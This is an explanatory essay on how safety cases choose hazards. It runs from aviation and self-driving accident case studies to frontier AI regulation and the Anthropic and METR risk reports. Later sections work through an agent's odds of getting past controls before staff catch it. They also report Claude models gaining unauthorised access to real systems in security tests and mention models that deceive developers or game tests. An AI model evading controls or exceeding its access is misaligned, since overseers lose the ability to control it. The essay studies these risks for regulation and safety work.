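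According to Charles Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlap, and Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how much it had left unfinished, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports.

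The ministry's team then rated H73 "tolerable". Its leader told the inquest that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable", according to Army Technology. No independent regulator existed to question the rating. According to the defence procurement organisation DE&S, the government created one, the Military Aviation Authority, as a result of the review.

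If the team had treated H73 as a credible way to lose the aircraft, it would have needed to show where spilled fuel could run, whether the duct's insulation had gaps, and how the crew could put out a fire. The crew could not have put out a fire, because they could not reach the bay and it had no fire suppression system. The team could also have checked the "improbable" rating against earlier fuel leaks and a duct that burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

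Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because BAE Systems' predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling modification only in about 1989, and the air force had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

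BAE Systems accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*).

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a rating that depended on the pilot

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s (Fortune, 2020).

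A failure's severity rating determines how rare it must be. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen no more than about once in a billion and must not result from a single fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but cannot enforce rules, reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major".

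Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure). One sensor would then be reliable enough if its failure were rated major, but 10,000 times too unreliable if it were rated catastrophic. A higher rating would have ruled out the single-sensor design however reliable the sensor was, so Boeing would have needed a second sensor and evidence that the two would not fail together.

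The lower rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that they would respond in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a second pilot who reacted faster but wrote that the question needed more analysis. Boeing used these simulator tests to justify its hazard rating, but the NTSB later found that they had not reproduced the sensor failure, which also set off several confusing alerts in the accidents.

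Boeing's rating held only if pilots reacted in four seconds, so it needed evidence about the slowest pilots likely to fly the aircraft. Boeing already had one response slow enough to contradict that assumption, even though a single response does not show how an average pilot would perform.

The FAA did not know about the ten-second result because its rules did not require Boeing to disclose it. The agency had also delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In the 2020 *Final Committee Report*, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. The investigators found that Boeing employees had described MCAS as an addition to an existing system, partly to avoid closer FAA scrutiny, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Regulators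 normally get more involved when a system is new, so an applicant can reduce scrutiny by making a new system sound familiar.

Delegation is only part of the explanation, because the committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including the workings and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related safety findings, and it must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. The Act kept delegation but made it harder for a manufacturer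 to withhold an assumption like the four-second one. It protects less against assumptions that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Uber in Tempe: people who cross away from crosswalks

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 110 metres from the nearest crosswalk. NTSB investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as Fortune (2019) reported, so Uber's engineers had left the hazard out rather than underrated it.

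The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), each change made the software discard her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it did not recognise that she was crossing. A car at the road's 45 mph limit covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in roughly 30 metres once it brakes hard, so the radar detected her early enough for the car to stop.

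Uber relied on a person in the driving seat to deal with such failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. But Streetsblog USA notes that Uber had weakened this safeguard five months earlier by cutting the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was incompatible with its self-driving system. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff.

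About three-quarters of pedestrians who die on American roads are hit away from intersections, so the hazard was easy to foresee. To include it, Uber would have needed track tests at night with people crossing mid-block, some pushing bicycles or trolleys, and evidence that a lone operator could stay alert for a whole shift. Uber later told the NTSB that new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but a company can easily write software to avoid a crash once it knows the details.

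Regulators knew very little beforehand. Arizona did not ask Uber for a hazard list, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require them from companies testing on public roads (quoted in NHTSA's 2020 reply).

### Cruise in San Francisco: a safeguard that did the harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then misclassified the impact as a side-on collision and pulled over instead of remaining stopped, according to CarExpert. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres.

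Pulling over after a crash is normally a safeguard, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, but it becomes a hazard when someone is under the car. In a SACE-style table, one row would read "person under car; crash classified as side impact; car pulls over". Cruise would then have needed tests with dummies beneath the vehicle, a sensor that could detect a person there, or a rule that the car must not move until someone had checked the cameras.

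The hazard is rare enough that a team might rank it low. In its recall notice that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and five a year. A hazard can therefore rank higher just because the fleet grows.

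Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and intended to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself". California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this incomplete disclosure.

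Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those briefings. The firm did criticise the company's "passive, nontransparent approach". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise described the dragging in a later report to NHTSA. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission deserves more weight than the review, because Cruise commissioned the review itself.

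Better disclosure would not have prevented the woman's injuries. But regulators who did not know about the robotaxi's second movement would have investigated the collision, where a human driver was largely to blame, and missed the hazard the robotaxi had added.

### Waymo and the school buses: a known hazard that came back

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to do this, but in autumn 2025 some of them stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

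Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between two reasonable rules. One kept the car still for a stopped school bus, and the other required it to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Both rules had been in place for some time without this problem. In August, a software release changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. The software then began to classify the car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the path.

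The hazard list could have stayed the same throughout, since only the strength of a control changed. To catch this, Waymo would have needed to test each release on complete school bus stops, from the first flashing light until the arm folded back, and to run enough of these tests. If the new software wrongly drove on in one encounter out of 500, 300 independent tests would show no failure 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

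Waymo's monitoring found an event on 22 September, which its engineers later identified as the first of this kind. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after the media reported an incident in Atlanta. Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The evidence that NHTSA (2025) demanded on 3 December is a fair guide to what a regulator wants once it ranks a hazard highly:

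- the criteria by which the car or a remote worker decides to pass a stopped bus;
- how many times each vehicle had encountered one;
- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after;
- an explanation of the decision that led to it;
- every related test, analysis and design change, including drafts and work still planned.

NHTSA could compel answers with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, but it asked only after the cars had passed buses with children nearby. Tanya Topka, who directs its defects office, also asked whether Waymo would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested. Stopping at those times would have narrowed the ODD and reduced the danger while engineers looked for the cause.

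The Austin district reported five more violations in November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Changing the rule about blocking other vehicles could not have prevented this, because the remote worker made the error. Waymo would need separate evidence on how often remote workers misjudge a bus and whether the car should proceed on their answer when its own sensors detect an extended arm.

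Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo maintains that its cars do better around school buses than people do. That may be true, but average drivers are a low standard here, and a careful driver would have waited.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. That could be true even if the fix reduced the rate of violations. For example, if there were ten violations a month for two months before the fix and five a month for seven months after, 35 of the 55 would have come after it, although the rate had halved. Judging whether the fix worked would require the number of encounters with buses, but even the total number of incidents is hidden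 in the public version of NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. In early December, NHTSA's inquiry was still open and the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

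### The objection that safety cases confirm what teams believe

Some critics think the safety case method itself encourages such omissions. The best known is Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. A team starts from the claim that its system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. Evidence against the claim has no obvious place in the argument, so nobody is assigned to find it. A reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports the claims, and may never ask which claims are missing.

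After reviewing the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave similarly called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

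Leveson has also suggested that regulators come to share the applicant's way of thinking when they review its argument. Ladkin (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, asked why engineers who do delegated work in civil aviation did not then suffer from the same bias "in spades". That is a poor defence of aviation after the 737 MAX accidents, but it still supports the use of safety cases. The MAX went through conventional certification and Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan, so confirmation bias can evidently occur without a safety case. These accidents do not show whether writing one makes the bias stronger.

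Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reply that people could ask the same questions about any safety activity. The reply is fair, but a lack of evidence for the alternatives doesn't show that safety cases work. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that teams would stop assuming from the start that a system is safe.

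### Recorded reasons, independent challenge and counter-evidence

Defenders of safety cases recommend that teams record why they set each hazard aside, so that reviewers can test the reason. Reviewers can check "pilots will correct this within four seconds" against simulator results, while the vaguer "pilots will correct this" is hard to dispute. Records alone are not enough, though, since the Nimrod's log openly listed H73 as unfinished. Tim Kelly, the York researcher, warned of safety cases in which teams claim to have dealt with all identified hazards but cite a log that doesn't fully support this. A regulator can guard against this by sampling the log's open and excluded entries as well as the finished ones.

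Independent challenge should help catch missed hazards, but only if the challengers do the work and do not share the team's assumptions. Suppose three organisations each have a 30% chance of missing a hazard. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is under 3%. If all three start out believing that the aircraft is safe anyway, the chance could be close to 30%. The Nimrod safety case involved three organisations, one of them hired for its independence. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role, because they know how crews really use it.

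Audits can also miss flaws in a safety case. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The most direct way to answer Leveson's criticism is to have someone look for evidence that the system is unsafe. The "defeaters" in Bloomfield and colleagues' templates and the negative safety case proposed in Southampton both do this. In at least four of the five cases here, evidence against a reassuring belief was available before the accident or, for Waymo, before anyone was hurt.

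| Case | Comfortable belief | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Thirty years of flying show that the aircraft is safe | Fuel leaks, and a burst duct in 2004 |
| 737 MAX | Pilots will respond in about four seconds | A test pilot took more than ten in 2012 |
| Uber | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | People already crossed at that spot |
| Waymo | The cars stay stopped for school buses | Company monitoring in September 2025, then school bus cameras |

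The school district's bus cameras are especially valuable because Waymo did not control them. They record violations whether or not the company has thought to monitor for them. Projects could arrange in advance to collect similar outside evidence, for example from fire crews or hospital staff who work around the machines.

Searching for counter-evidence costs money and could continue indefinitely, and a team that treated every bad result as decisive would never finish. One slow pilot, for example, might be an outlier. A team can reasonably give priority to results that would change a hazard's rating if they were typical, and then test whether they are. Boeing could have done this by testing more pilots in a simulator before it settled on a single sensor.

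None of these remedies is easy to keep up. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written years after the Nimrod review, reports that safety cases still too often collected evidence without coherently linking it to the safety claim. The authority's audits also found a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, even though the review had made the consequences well known across British defence.

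## Who chooses the hazards for advanced AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to publish documents much like safety cases. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. So far the developers have mostly chosen the hazards themselves, although European law now specifies a few and Congress is considering how much say the US government should have in the choice.

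### Unacceptable outcomes come first

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed a six-step method in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the models, and where it will operate. The developer then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) leaving the company's servers. In the remaining steps, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and assesses the parts separately and then together.

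The developer therefore chooses the hazards in the second step. Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent and lists theft of the model's weights, biological weapons and large cyber attacks as the hazards. If the agent might also delete a hospital's patient records while tidying its storage, no later step is designed to identify that missing hazard. Even if the company identified it, the hazard might not qualify, because Clymer and colleagues limit their method to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

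For each outcome, the developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing it, that controls would stop the model, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. To show that the model is incapable, a red team thinks of ways to cause the outcome and gives the model harmless tasks that require similar skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some methods, so the developer must also argue that its team is about as inventive as real attackers.

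An argument from controls needs an estimate of how often the model could get past them. Suppose the developer will withdraw all its models as soon as it catches one serious attempt. If attempts are independent, then

P(an attempt succeeds before staff catch one) = P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)].

In a hypothetical test, the agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, staff catch it in 18%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, its chance of success is 2/20, or 10%. The true figure could be higher, because the agent may learn about the controls from each unnoticed failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the agent practice attempts before the test.

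### A risk case beside the safety case

Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to review a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, much like the negative safety case proposed in Southampton. They cite Leveson's warning that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice, and Haddon-Cave's similar concern. The regulator would hear both sides before deciding, ideally over several rounds and partly in person. It could pay for the outside team so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

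An outside team might well think of the deleted hospital records, but without access to the model and to internal test results, it could do little more than speculate. A team whose job is to argue that a system is dangerous may also prefer alarming hazards to likely ones, so the regulator would still have to rank the hazards.

### What regulators gain and lose

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares safety cases with fixed rules. To write a rule, officials have to know which safety practices work, and the rule may soon be out of date. With a safety case, the developer has to know this instead. The developer usually knows more than officials do and can use a better method as soon as one exists. However, the regulator's decisions are less consistent because each depends on judgement, and outsiders find it harder to check a long, partly confidential argument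 than a published rule.

Buhl and colleagues think both fixed rules and safety cases could be open to manipulation. Companies can lobby over rules and exploit gaps in them, but a subjective review can let a weak safety case through. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for the most advanced models, mainly because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies develop it. They would add fixed rules for well-understood risks, and turn what regulators learn from the leading models into rules for later models of similar ability. Those later rules would spread knowledge of a hazard from one developer to the rest. The American car industry's trade group wants to prevent that kind of spread for self-driving vehicles.

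The developer's greater knowledge is a better reason to let it choose the safeguards than to let it choose the hazards. The developer has a commercial reason to leave out a hazard that could delay a release, and a hospital, for example, knows more than the developer about what would happen if it lost its records.

Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the safety objectives, and that reviewers should assess the choice if developers set them. Their illustrative objective is a limit of one in 10 million a year on the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues' example is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the system is deployed, which for a one-year deployment is 10,000 times as high. The choice of objective can by itself exclude hazards, since neither limit would cover an agent that killed ten people.

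### The EU's fixed list and open search

The European Union combines a fixed list with an open one. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to meet the Act's duties. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must always assess four risks:

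- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model helps with large or sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on what they know about their own and similar models, including incidents and near misses, and then decide which risks are systemic. They write and analyse scenarios for each systemic risk. They describe the search and its results in a report to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can question both.

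This is close to the compromise that the drone and railway rules suggested, with fixed categories for familiar dangers and an open search for the rest. It also shares a weakness with the railway method, because the developer decides whether a newly found risk is systemic, just as the company decides whether a railway change is "significant". The loss of one hospital's records probably would not count as systemic.

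The Code is voluntary, but a developer that has not signed it must still comply with the Act in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

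In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus, including among US states, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their general plans for managing risk. Developers still choose which hazards to assess, but publication lets outsiders criticise their choices.

### Anthropic's own list

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started with one hazard. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

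By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered three subjects: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. One of the eight claims in the misalignment section is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. Stating this claim explicitly is good practice because a reviewer can then directly challenge whether the list of threats is complete.

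The report does not cover cyber offence and harmful manipulation as separate subjects, although the EU Code requires Anthropic to assess both. The same model can therefore have one hazard list for the public and another for the AI Office.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company had already listed this hazard, but its safeguard was weaker than it believed, as with Waymo and the school buses.

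### METR's review of one hazard

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. That basis weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

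The reviewers read an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Because of these examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Readers still cannot judge the withheld examples themselves.

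Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report. The review is therefore better evidence about how well Anthropic argued its case on misalignment than about whether Anthropic chose the right hazards.

Reviewers can, however, widen a hazard that the company has defined too narrowly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

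Anthropic's August report included an updated threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that both sets a threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it has a lot of control over when a hazard gets closer attention.

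METR had much more access for the November review. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over the analysis they published. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

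A month earlier, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that the company could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The new terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding, but they give METR no power that Anthropic can't take away.

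METR chose the hazard itself in an earlier pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is closer to a risk case because an outside body put the same question to four developers, although they still had to agree to take part.

### What the pending US bills would change

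Three bills in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills as of 4 December 2026, when none was law.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could require | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
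| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with federal safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and human oversight | Block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation and a licence | Approve each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |

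The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most influence over the choice of hazards, because they would write the standards. They could also limit the pace of development, which matters for hazards that build up over several models, such as automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. If a coding agent deleted a hospital's records, its developer might have to pay even if nobody had listed that hazard, so developers would have a reason to look for others.

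Most of that bill's measures would start only after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Officials might therefore have to decide whether to stop a model before they had written the standards for judging it.

Legal definitions can also add or remove hazards. The Great American AI Act was a federal draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), points out that state laws define catastrophic risk as harm from a "single incident", but the draft did not include this condition. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model contributed to ten separate accidents that each killed ten people, none would reach that threshold, but a definition without the single-incident condition might cover them together. However, the draft's definition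 of a critical safety incident was narrower, because it left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls.

The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy both federal and state lists. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for these models. Representative Jay Obernolte (2026) announced that version with Representative Lori Trahan, but he is not a formal backer of the revised bill.

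### How far the comparison with robots and vehicles holds

The pond robot does one job in one pond, but a general-purpose model has no comparable operational design domain (ODD), because millions of people can use it for purposes its developer never considered. Buhl and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to assess every scenario individually, and suggest that developers may need separate safety cases for particular applications. A hospital's safety case for the coding agent could assess the risk of deleted records without covering every other use. But it would not cover hazards that arise before release, such as stolen weights or an accident during testing.

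Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A safety case limited to the released product would not have covered this hazard.

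AI developers may have less accident data than vehicle makers, and no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, but they can search an enormous number of transcripts for near misses like these. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for an outside review by METR, it discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts, which led it to the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million found no others of similar severity.

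Most of the 481 million transcripts did not involve a model that could reach real systems, so the four incidents found in them do not give a useful accident rate. How a company explains an incident affects which hazard it studies next. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), critics objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the configuration error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later retreated from that position. An engineer who blamed only the configuration would check the network settings and might never test whether a model stops when it encounters signs that its targets are real.

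Reviewers of AI models also have fewer established methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. An assessor who worries that a model hides its intentions may therefore not know what test to ask for, whereas one who worries about how a vehicle will respond to a fire hose can put a hose on a test track.

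The difference in legal powers depends on the country. The European Commission can order changes to an AI model, while the US federal vehicle regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after a vehicle is on the road. But NHTSA could threaten Waymo with daily fines if the company withheld its school bus videos. If Anthropic refused to give METR a transcript or to add a hazard to its list, METR could only disclose the refusal publicly.
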